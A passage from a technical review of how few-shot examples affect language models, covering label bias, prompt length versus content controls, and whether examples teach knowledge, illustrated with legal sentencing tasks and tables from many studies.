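This gives 0.63 / 0.80 = 0.79 for prison and 0.37 / 0.20 = 1.85 for a fine, and rescaling the two to add up to one brings the probability of prison back to 30 percent. On real tasks the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. It requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also cannot correct a deeper error, for example if the three cases lead the model to ignore the value of the stolen goods.

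Bias of this kind doesn't always lower a score. If 60 percent of the test cases end in prison, a model that always answers "prison" scores 60 percent, which may be higher than it would score by judging each case. The same three examples could help on one test and hurt on another, depending on whether their labels match the most common answer. Qwen-14B-Chat's jump on LexEval's penalty prediction could have happened this way if the three examples happened to show the most common sentencing ranges.

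### How far these biases persist

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, repeated the test with four film reviews and found less majority-label bias in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

Large commercial models from 2024 still showed this bias in medicine. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fixed number of labelled photographs of skin lesions. The share of new lesions that the models called malignant rose almost linearly with the share of malignant examples. The models also picked up separate rates for different groups of patients. When malignancy was more common among the examples from one range of skin tones, predictions for the two groups diverged by up to 30 percentage points. A similar bias could arise in criminal cases if the examples from one group of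 defendants happened to end in prison more often.

Labelled examples also did not reliably correct a bias that a model already had. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort students by learning style. For one distinction, 114 students were of one type and 39 were of the other. Given examples, GPT-4o correctly identified 112 of the 114 and none of the 39. For another distinction, examples reversed the direction of GPT-4o's bias.

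Skewed examples can also bias a model strongly in one direction but not the other. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used LLaMA-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, keeping the answers fixed while changing the four examples. On one of the two datasets, people accepted 56.5 percent of the answers. The model accepted between 55 and 58 percent when the examples were balanced or had three rejections and one acceptance. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86.0 percent, wrongly accepting 66 answers and wrongly rejecting 7. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards "yes" and the examples strengthened that tendency. Only one example set had three acceptances, and it also differed in the types of question it contained, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

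In the most extreme case, all the examples in a prompt share a label, as in the theft prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight examples and asked them to choose between pairs such as "cat" and "dog". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models got at most 12 percent of the dogs right, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. For Qwen3-8B, including one "dog" label among the eight raised accuracy on dogs from 0 to 42 percent. Liu assigned the labels without regard to whether they were true, so the experiment measures the effect of the labels, not of correct examples.

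Liu also tried nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on the nonsense words in the examples and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". They seem to have treated the labels in the examples as the only permitted answers, which would be a serious problem for a prompt whose solved crimes include no burglary. Calibration removed only part of the effect. Using the prompt format its developers had trained it on cut the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with further training.

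Newer and larger models show a smaller drift. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions in the same conversation, answered mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier answers moved the verdict by about five percentage points on average. On items where the model had been unsure, the shift was about twice as large relative to the variation in the data. Five earlier answers had the same effect as 50, and their position in the conversation made no difference, which is evidence against recency bias. However, these were whole exchanges on varied subjects, and Temkit distinguishes their effect from the majority-label bias of labelled examples.

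Order still matters, but a preference for the last label can't fully explain why. Li, Wang and colleagues balanced the labels in their classification tests and still found that order changed the scores. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set. In multiple-choice tests, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), balancing the labels by spreading the correct option letters evenly across the examples may worsen the preference for certain positions in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

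A comparison across 50 benchmarks suggests that many models use their examples poorly even when the examples hold useful information. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, gave models past cases with known outcomes and compared the results with prompts that held none. Average accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No examples | With examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
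| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.6 | 60.5 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.9 | 65.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | 78.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 41.9 | −11.6 |

The prompts held as many past cases as each model could process within the test's limits, sometimes hundreds, so length may be part of the cause. But when Mo and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B only to turn the same cases into numbers, and had a separate program built for structured data make the predictions, average accuracy was 82.3 percent. The cases evidently contained information that the language model had not used. On five tasks with unbalanced labels, this method beat ordinary few-shot prompting by 14.5 points on a measure that counts each class equally, as one would expect if the labels were swaying the language models.

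### Prompts unlike the training data

Examples can also hurt by making the whole prompt unfamiliar. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, created an artificial task in which each letter's value is calculated from the previous letter's value. For example, if A is 100, B is 101 and C is 103, the rules are "add one" and "add two". They trained small models on short pieces of these chains, mixed with unrelated letters, then asked them for complete chains.

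Without an example, the models computed each value correctly but almost never put the letters in the right order. One example showed them the order, and accuracy rose sharply, but with more examples it levelled off or declined. Yin and Wang propose that the first example supplied all the useful information, while each additional one made the prompt less like the training texts, which never contained a complete chain. They checked this by varying the length of the test chains. Extra examples did no harm when the chains were close in length to the training pieces, and the decline appeared as the difference in length grew.

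The explanation fits the data, but it is the researchers' proposal, and the models were tiny by commercial standards. If it carries over to larger models, it may also help explain why the legal model Fuzi-Mingcha lost 4.3 points on LawBench, which Fei and colleagues blamed on weakened instruction-following. If its legal training consisted mostly of single questions, each with one answer, a prompt with a solved question before the real one would also have differed from most of that training. Adding solved examples to some of the training questions and repeating the benchmark would test the idea.

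## Experiments that separate length from content

An ordinary few-shot test cannot show whether examples hurt performance through their length or their content, because each added example changes both. Suppose a model scores 60 percent without examples and 58 percent with three solved cases. The extra length may have lowered the score by seven points while the content raised it by five, or the length may have had no effect while the content lowered the score by two. The tester should shorten the cases if length caused the drop and replace them if content did.

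Swapping examples instead of adding them often fails to separate length from content, because better examples may also be longer. The solutions that Zhang and colleagues retrieved, for example, were longer. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests how well models interpret measurements from materials physics, uses examples that fill roughly 100,000 tokens. Adding more would have required either coarser data or a longer prompt that could itself change the score, so the paper did not vary the number of examples separately.

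One way to separate length from content is a length-matched control, which replaces the examples with other text of equal length. Comparing the control with a prompt without examples measures the effect of length, and comparing it with the prompt containing the real examples measures the effect of content.

### Random text in place of examples

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, applied this idea to 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models did two tasks in Ukrainian, sorting 204 news texts by topic and predicting the outcome of 196 court cases, with seven possible answers in each task. Two models gave unusable answers. In the other ten, examples raised the news score by 24 points on average and the court score by only 3.4.

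Ovcharov then looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, and the list at the point where it is about to answer largely determines what it writes. If h₀ is that list after the bare prompt and h₁ the list after the prompt with examples, then

shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a larger shift means that the examples changed the model's internal state more. If examples hurt by distorting this state, as is commonly assumed, models with larger shifts should lose more performance.

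The prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as the bare ones, however, and length alone can move the state. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random text of equal length, measured the shift again, and attributed the difference to content:

content score = shift with examples − shift with random text

For Llama 3.3 70B the shift was 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text. That leaves a content score of 0.067 and puts 79 percent of the shift down to length. The table lists all ten models, with score changes in points and the length share calculated from the two shifts:

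| Model | News | Court cases | Shift, examples | Shift, random text | Length share | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | +23.5 | +3.1 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | +47.5 | +5.1 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% | 0.246 |
| Falcon3 7B | +29.4 | +9.7 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 31% | 0.224 |
| Qwen3 8B | +37.3 | +9.7 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 33% | 0.219 |
| Nemotron 8B | +26.0 | +1.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.213 |
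| Mistral Nemo 12B | +26.0 | +1.0 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 21% | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 14B | +35.0 | −0.5 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 16% | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 32B | +14.7 | +1.5 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11% | 0.139 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.5 | +4.6 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13% | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% | 0.067 |

Models with higher content scores tended to gain more from examples on the news task. The rank correlation between content score and gain, which would be 1 if both put the models in the same order, was +0.65 (p = 0.043) on the news task and +0.59 (p = 0.074) on the court cases.

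In a last experiment, Ovcharov stopped Llama from attending to the examples when it answered. Its news score rose from 55.9 percent to 59.3, slightly above the 58.3 it scored without examples. Ovcharov concluded that the distortion account is wrong, that Llama's shift came almost entirely from length, and that the content of the examples had hurt its performance.

### What the tables support

The study found almost no harm. Llama's score fell by 5 questions out of 204 on the news task and by 2 out of 196 on the court cases, and Qwen3 14B's fell by one court case. Ovcharov ran a paired test on each result, and none of these falls was significant. Even the largest could not have been, because a loss of five questions has an exact p-value of 0.06 even if no other answer changed.

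Length also matters less than the study's summary suggests. It accounts for about 22 percent of the shift in the typical model. Ovcharov's summary puts the share at 40 to 79 percent, but that holds for only three of the 12 models: Llama, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek R1 14B, which is one of the two models with unusable answers. Ovcharov also writes that the two models that got worse have the lowest content scores. That is true of Llama, but Qwen3 14B has the fourth lowest, and two models that score below it, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B, improved on both tasks.

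The correlation depends heavily on Llama, not on Granite as reported. Ovcharov writes that leaving out Granite weakens it most, to 0.50. Recalculating it from the table gives 0.86 without Granite and 0.51 without Llama, and 0.51 is no longer significant with nine models. Without both Llama and Gemma, the two models whose news scores barely moved, it is 0.30.

The raw shift was already positively correlated with the gain, so the random-text control did not reverse the sign of the relationship, contrary to Ovcharov's claim. Ovcharov gives the raw correlation as +0.20, but the table yields a linear correlation of +0.37 and a rank correlation of +0.42. The control improves the prediction by rank but hardly at all by the linear measure, which rises only to +0.42 for the content score.

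Much of the remaining pattern may have a simpler explanation. Mistral 7B scored 6.9 percent on the news task without examples, about half of what guessing among seven topics would give, so it was probably answering in the wrong form. Examples would correct that, and a model about to write a topic label should be in quite a different state from one about to write a sentence. A high content score may therefore partly measure how much a model needed to learn about the form of the answer.

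Subtracting one shift from another is also a doubtful way to isolate content, because each shift measures only the distance from the same starting point, and two prompts can move the model's state equally far in different directions. If random text turned the state 45 degrees one way and examples turned it 45 degrees the other way, both shifts would be 0.29 and the content score would be zero, although the two final states would be at right angles. Comparing the state after examples directly with the state after random text would avoid this.

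The most serious gap is that Ovcharov never scored the models' answers after random text. The control shows that length changed Llama's internal state, but not that it made Llama get any question wrong. The blocking experiment does measure accuracy, but the gain of seven questions is small, and the block applied only to the last token before the answer, so the question's tokens could still draw on the examples and pass information along. Blocking can also lower scores by itself. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, neutral text that a model could see did not lower its score on a search task at 32,000 tokens, but masking the same text lowered it by 46 points.

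The large difference between the two tasks remains, as does the case for a control, but the difference needs careful interpretation. To fit the smaller models, Ovcharov cut each legal example to 300 characters, at most 6 percent of a typical court decision. The average gain of 3.4 points from these fragments is weak evidence about the effect of whole cases.

### Controls that measure the score

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used a control of equal length to test Qwen3-VL 32B, a model that reads images as well as text. On counting questions, 16 examples raised the model's score above its zero-shot level, but replacing their content with blank images of matched length lowered the score below that level. On this task, the content of the examples therefore more than offset the harm that came with the added length. A test without the control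 would have shown only the net gain. Blank images also lowered scores on the study's other two tasks below their zero-shot levels.

The most thorough test of this kind concerns instructions instead of solved examples. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, studied Skills, documents that tell a coding agent how to work with a particular tool. They gave four models 50 web projects of 20 tasks each, under three conditions: no document, a relevant one, and an irrelevant one within 5 percent of the same length. They ran 117 pairings of document and project three times each and counted the tasks that a model solved within two attempts (changes in points):

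| Model | Relevant document | Share from length | Share from content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Relevant documents lowered every model's average, but apparently for different reasons. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, an irrelevant document of the same length caused either most of the same drop or a larger one. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, length alone did almost no harm, and the drop came from the relevant document's content. If the same is true of solved cases, whether length or content does the harm depends on the model, and a tester would have to check each one.

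This study has stronger evidence for an effect of length than for an effect of content. The length effects for Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder are clearly different from zero, whereas GPT-5.1's total loss might be due to chance. The "length" column also includes any harm from following irrelevant instructions, so it probably overstates the harm from length alone.

Yang and Fan also found that a document's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. In 74 percent of pairings, the same document helped at least one model and hurt at least one other, much as the examples did in LexEval. In a smaller experiment that tested examples directly, they removed the sample code from the document in five pairings where it had helped. The average score across all four models rose by 0.7 points, but the average for the three models other than Sonnet fell by 4.2, which implies that Sonnet scored about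 15 points higher without the samples.

### What to use as filler

A length-matched control is only as good as its filler. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* compared three kinds on MMLU, each adding 4,096 tokens to the prompt of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | |
| Neutral text | 57.5 | −1.6 |
| Neutral text that the model cannot attend to | 53.9 | −5.2 |
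| Blank space | 36.0 | −23.1 |

Adding 4,096 tokens of filler lowered this model's score by 2 points or by 23, depending on the type of filler. Blank space did not cause such a drop at 2,048 tokens, so a control that works at one length may not work at another. These differences weaken the evidence that Du and colleagues drew from blank and masked filler. The same problem applies to Ovcharov's random text, because random tokens are unlike anything in a model's training data and may disrupt its performance more than ordinary prose would. Ovcharov acknowledges that they differ from real examples in more than meaning.

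Two alternatives stay closer to real examples. One is the neutral-sentence control that Qiu and colleagues used, which keeps the prompt's layout and replaces only the reviews. The other is to scramble the examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) took two examples of a copying task and shuffled their 16 tokens, leaving the separators in place. The scrambled version has the same length and tokens as the real one, and the question stays at the same position, so only the pattern is missing. In a legal prompt, though, the scrambled words would still include "theft" and "prison", which could sway the answer. It is safer to use two kinds of filler and trust a length effect only if it appears with both.

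### The same length, different examples

Holding length fixed and varying the examples gives a different kind of evidence, since a difference in score cannot then come from total length. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, did this with DNA. The models had to translate a string of DNA letters into a string of amino acids, in which every three letters stand for one amino acid, by working out the code from solved examples. One prompt held 64 examples of 100 letters each, and the other held 4 examples of 1,600, so both contained 6,400 letters (percent correct):

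| Model | 64 short examples | 4 long examples | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.2 | 15.6 | −16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.9 | 25.6 | −11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 24.5 | −11 |

All three models did better with short examples. Both prompts contained about the same number of three-letter groups, so the long examples provided about as much information. A likely reason is that matching each amino acid to its three letters is much harder near the end of a string of 1,600 letters. A solved legal case may pose a similar difficulty if the deciding fact is on page 14 of the judgment.

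Lin and colleagues do not state how long the test strings were, which weakens the result. If the strings matched the examples in length, the models given long examples also faced longer questions. That could explain part of the gap, since in a separate test Gemini's accuracy fell from 12.6 percent on strings of 100 to 300 letters to 5.9 percent on strings of 500 to 700. The comparison still matters for law and medicine because, as Lin and colleagues point out, users whose tasks have long inputs are more likely to have a few long examples than many short ones.

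Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, asked whether all available examples are worth including. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with many random subsets of the examples on three reasoning tasks, used a statistical model to estimate how much each example contributed, and ranked the examples by that estimate. Prompts with the best-ranked examples often scored far higher than prompts with the same number of the worst-ranked. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best-ranked examples worked almost as well as all 42. On recognising geometric shapes, about 10 of the best worked at least as well as 30 of the worst.

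The researchers then built a procedure around this finding. It first searches for a good subset, with a preference for small ones. The model next uses that subset as examples while it writes new worked solutions to all the practice questions, and the correct ones form a new, larger collection. The search then repeats on the new collection. Averages over 16 reasoning tasks were (percent correct):

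| Model | All examples | Selected subset | All, rewritten | Selected from the rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.3 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Mistral Large | 84.8 | 86.7 | 83.7 | 88.1 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 60.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 67.6 |

Selecting a subset improved every model's average both times, but selection both drops bad examples and shortens the prompt, so the gain could have come from either. Going from a selected subset to the full rewritten collection is more informative because it lengthens the prompt again. This raised the scores of the Gemini and Claude models but lowered Mistral Large's by 3 points and Mistral NeMo's by 5. Longer prompts may hurt the Mistral models more, but each model wrote its own solutions, so the Mistral collections may also have been worse.

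A firm with 40 solved cases should not assume that all 40 belong in the prompt. Searching for a good subset requires labelled cases to score each candidate subset on, so three solved cases are not enough. It also takes repeated trials, and Wan and colleagues allowed 32 runs per round.

### A design that would settle it

A decisive test would vary length and content independently. Legal cases lend themselves to this because a solved case can appear either as a one-paragraph summary or as the full judgment, with the same outcome. For each set of cases, the tester would run five prompts on the same questions:

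- the solved cases as summaries
- the solved cases as full judgments
- neutral text as long as the summaries
- neutral text as long as the judgments
- the summaries, padded with neutral text to the length of the judgments

A sixth run with no added text gives the ordinary zero-shot score. All six prompts should specify the form of the answer equally clearly.

With invented numbers, the first four prompts could explain the two-point loss from 60 to 58 percent in either of these ways (percent correct):

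| Prompt | If length is the cause | If content is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 60 | 60 |
| Neutral text, short | 59 | 60 |
| Neutral text, long | 53 | 60 |
| Solved cases, short | 64 | 58 |
| Solved cases, long | 58 | 58 |

An ordinary test with full judgments would give the same result in both columns, a score of 60 without examples and 58 with them. In the length column, long neutral text lowers the score by seven points and the cases add five at either length, so a lawyer who switched to summaries would gain four points over using no examples. In the content column, neutral text has no effect and the cases lower the score by two points at any length, so shortening them would not help.

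Length and content may also interact. The value of the solved cases at each length is their score minus the score with equally long neutral text, so the interaction is

(cases, long − neutral, long) − (cases, short − neutral, short)

This is zero in both columns above. A negative value would mean that cases help less when they are long, perhaps because the model fails to use the decisive facts in a full judgment. A positive value would mean that the full judgments contain something useful that the summaries omit. The padded summaries help separate the effects of length and content because they have the same content as the summaries but are as long as the judgments.

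Because scores vary so much with the choice of examples, the tester should use about ten sets of cases, each in a short and a long form. With 500 questions, the design needs 25,500 replies per model, including the zero-shot run, and a second kind of filler would add 10,000 to 15,000. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle with open models, since Ovcharov spent $95 on computing for all 12 models.

At least one of the models tested should have a reversal too large to be due to chance, such as Qwen-7B-Chat's loss of 214 correct answers on named-entity recognition. If a model loses only five questions, the loss is too small to show how much comes from length and how much from content.

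## Whether examples teach knowledge or only show the task

There are two views of how a language model uses solved cases that a lawyer includes in a prompt. On the task recognition view, the cases only show the model what the lawyer wants, and its knowledge of the law comes from training. On the task learning view, the cases can also supply a rule or fact that was not in the training data. If the recognition view is right, it would help explain why examples sometimes make answers worse, because a model that already understands the task gains little from them but can still be harmed by the extra length or misleading content.

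### Examples with random labels

The best-known evidence for the recognition view comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022), which tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt held 16 examples. In one condition the examples had their correct labels. In another, each label was drawn at random from the permitted ones, so an enthusiastic review might be labelled "negative".

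Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, the models still kept 92 to 100 percent of the gain from correct examples in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the score dropped by nearly 10 percent but stayed above the score without examples.

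To find out what the models were using, Min and colleagues changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the texts with sentences from unrelated sources lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. When the examples no longer paired texts with labels, scores were about the same as with no examples, or lower. The models were therefore using the kind of text, the list of permitted answers and the layout. Using more than eight examples improved scores little, which makes sense if a few are enough to show those things.

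Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks, if learning means picking up which answers go with which inputs. The models did learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the format and the permitted answers. The researchers add that examples may not work at all on a task whose correct answers the model cannot already produce from its training. A lawyer's question about a new statute would be such a task.

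Some losses were larger than the averages, reaching nearly 14 points for one model on financial news. Random labels also contain no consistent alternative rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would follow one. Qiu and colleagues' results with altered film reviews suggest that some models would.

### New labels and reversed labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two abilities more carefully. They define task recognition by an equation:

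p(answer | question, text–label pairs) = p(answer | question, texts, labels)

One prompt shows the model which label belongs to which text, and another gives it the same texts and labels without the pairing. If the results are the same, the pairing contributes nothing and the model is only recognising the task.

The researchers tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets, with up to 32 examples. To measure task recognition alone, they gave the examples random labels. To measure task learning, they removed the instructions, replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and reassigned the numbers for each test question, so a model could succeed only by working out from the examples which number stood for which class.

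Recognition hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing. Learning improved with larger models and more examples. Small models mostly did worse with numbers as labels than with random labels, but with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with ordinary labels. Min and colleagues mostly used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, where the gap between correct and random labels is small.

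A model that learns that "0" means a negative review has only learned a new name for a distinction it already makes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scores with number labels improved much less with model size. Learning a sentencing rule is even less like learning a new name for a familiar class.

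Reversed labels are a stricter test because the model has to go against its training. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models up to eight examples in which the labels "positive" and "negative" were consistently swapped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the reversed labels on 52.6 percent of film reviews, which is about chance. With correctly labelled examples, it scored 92.5 percent. The paper's headline result, an override rate of exactly zero, is not evidence because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

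Other results are less discouraging:

- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters learned reversed labels on tasks that depend on understanding a supplied text.
- In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned reversed labels for financial news, using a test from the many-shot research of Agarwal and colleagues (2024). It needed substantially more examples for this than to adopt a persona.
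- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that examples alone struggled severely with reversed labels, while fine-tuning did much better, especially in combination with examples.

A few cases decided under an amended statute may likewise leave a model wavering between the old version and the new one.

Studies of models' internals also suggest that recognition and learning are different abilities. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced them to different attention heads. The recognition heads attended mostly to the labels in the examples and tended to be the same across datasets, while the learning heads attended mostly to the question and varied more. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that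 models with stronger competition were worse at using examples.

### What three solved cases leave open

Even a model that learns perfectly from examples can only learn what they contain. Suppose a country punishes theft according to the sum stolen. Below a first threshold there is no charge. From there up to a second threshold the sentence is one year, and above that it is four years. The prompt holds three solved cases:

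- 2,000 stolen: no charge
- 5,000 stolen: one year
- 40,000 stolen: four years

The new case is a theft of 20,000. The examples show that the first threshold lies between 2,000 and 5,000 and the second between 5,000 and 40,000, so the prompt doesn't determine whether the sentence is one year or four.

The model will still answer, and its answer will depend on assumptions from its training. If the second threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the probability that it is above 20,000 is 20,000/35,000, or 57 percent, and one year is the better guess. But legislators might tend to set thresholds by multiples, so that the threshold is equally likely to fall between 5,000 and 10,000, between 10,000 and 20,000, or between 20,000 and 40,000. The probability then drops to 33 percent, and four years is the better guess. The model would not need to guess if the prompt included one sentence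 of statute: theft of 3,000 or more carries one year, and theft of 30,000 or more carries four.

More examples would narrow the range. If each new case falls exactly in the middle of the remaining gap, two more cases fix the first threshold to within 1,000 and six more fix the second. Real cases are not so well placed, and with sums spread at random between 5,000 and 40,000, it would take about 70 cases on average to fix the second threshold that closely. Even then, the thresholds hold only if the sum alone determines the sentence, and the same three sentences would also fit a rule about previous convictions.

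Examples are much more useful if the model already knows the candidate rules. Suppose its weights hold the theft statutes of three countries:

| Country | One year from | Four years from | Fits the three cases? | Sentence for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 30,000 | Yes | One year |
| B | 3,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Four years |
| C | 1,000 | 30,000 | No, because 2,000 would bring a charge | One year |

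The three cases rule out country C. A fourth, in which a theft of 15,000 led to a one-year sentence, would leave only country A. Four cases are enough to identify which of several known statutes applies, but far too few to specify an unknown one.

### Too few examples for too many rules

Professional tests cover many rules, and a few examples can state only some of them. If a test draws equally on R separate rules and the examples state k of them, the examples can directly answer at most k/R of the questions. LexEval's legal rules task has 1,000 questions about what particular articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code say. Knowing what one article says does not tell the model what another says, so if each question concerns a different article, three examples can supply the answers to only three questions, which is worth 0.3 points.

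If that is right, examples should change scores little on recall and more where the model has to fit its answer to an unfamiliar scheme. The scores that Li and colleagues published broadly follow this pattern. The table covers the nine models with scores both with and without examples (changes in points):

| Task | What the model has to do | Average change | Range | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
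| Legal concepts | Recall a definition | +0.4 | −4.6 to +6.0 | 6 |
| Legal rules | Recall what an article says | +4.7 | −1.7 to +13.8 | 7 |
| Legal evolution | Recall how the law changed | −0.1 | −6.4 to +8.1 | 4 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Solve exam questions | −0.6 | −6.0 to +2.6 | 6 |
| Legal calculation | Work out periods and sums | +0.2 | −3.6 to +2.6 | 4 |
| Element recognition | Label the legal elements in a sentence | +19.7 | +2.0 to +39.0 | 9 |
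| Relation extraction | Say how people or things are connected | +7.4 | −7.6 to +24.2 | 6 |
| Named-entity recognition | Pick out people, sums and other details | −5.9 | −42.8 to +31.6 | 3 |
| Penalty prediction | Choose a sentencing range | +7.7 | −5.6 to +33.3 | 6 |

On the three recall tasks, 20 of the 27 changes are within five points either way. On element recognition, by contrast, all nine models improved, and those that had done worst without examples generally gained most. The labels come from a legal technology competition, so a model could understand a sentence and still not know how the organisers wanted it labelled. Three examples can convey some of that. Supporters of the recognition view would say the examples showed the model what was wanted, and supporters of the teaching view would say they taught it a convention, but neither group would call it legal knowledge.

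The kind of task predicts how much examples change a model's score better than it predicts whether the score rises or falls. Named-entity recognition also depends on a labelling scheme, but the examples lowered most models' scores on it.

### Gains on rules that no example showed

Some models did gain on recall. Qwen-14B-Chat rose from 38.6 to 49.7 percent on legal rules, or 111 more correct answers out of 1,000. Chance is an implausible cause, because a paired test would give a z of at least 3.7 even if as many answers as possible had changed between right and wrong. The content of three articles cannot explain 111 more correct answers either. The model must have either known the other articles already or become better at choosing between options without knowing them.

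There are several ways this could happen:

- The examples may show that the question asks for the wording of an article, so the model recalls the text instead of judging which option sounds reasonable.
- They may reduce a habit of choosing one letter too often.
- They may show whether a question can have more than one correct option.
- They may make the reply easier for the scoring program to read.

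The last of these probably explains most of ChatGLM2's gain on the same task, from 13.6 to 27.4 percent. Guessing would earn 25 percent on questions with four options and one right answer, so many of the replies behind the 13.6 score were probably in an unusable form. Qwen-14B-Chat started well above that level, and GPT-4 also gained 6.9 points, so the first explanation is more plausible for them.

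Giving the examples random labels could test these explanations. If three legal rules with deliberately wrong answers also raised Qwen-14B-Chat's score by about 11 points, none of the gain would come from the law in the examples.

### Hundreds of examples

With enough examples, coverage is less of an obstacle. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave a version of Llama-2-7B up to about 2,000 examples on five tasks of sorting short texts into categories. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by 50.8 at most. The software allowed the model to output only valid labels, so this gain cannot come from more readable replies.

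One of the datasets sorts users' requests into 151 categories. Ten examples can show at most ten of them, whereas a thousand show each about six or seven times. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model seeing an example of the right category for the first time. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model uses attention to find the relevant examples rather than combining them all into a complicated rule. Consistent with this, they found that accuracy hardly suffered when they stopped most examples from attending to one another. Selecting examples that resembled the question also helped much less once the prompt was full. On messages from bank customers, it added 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 with 1,500.

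Examples can teach in a useful sense, since they give the model information it then uses. But they work like a well-stocked file of precedents, which helps when the next case resembles one already in it. Consistent with this, *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) finds across 18 datasets that having enough examples matters more than choosing them carefully when the context window is large.

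The gains were smaller in stronger models. Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on the 151-category task with 50 to 3,000 examples. Accuracy levelled off early, and at least part of the improvement came from the models naming fewer categories that were not on the list.

### Overriding what a model expects

Examples can also make a model set aside something it learned in training. A vision-language model shown a picture of a peacock edited to have three legs may say that it has two, because birds normally do. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tested whether examples could correct such errors in five kinds of task, including counting legs and naming colours and shapes. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on pictures that contradict the usual expectation, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary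 pictures. If the examples had only shown the form of the answer, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture.

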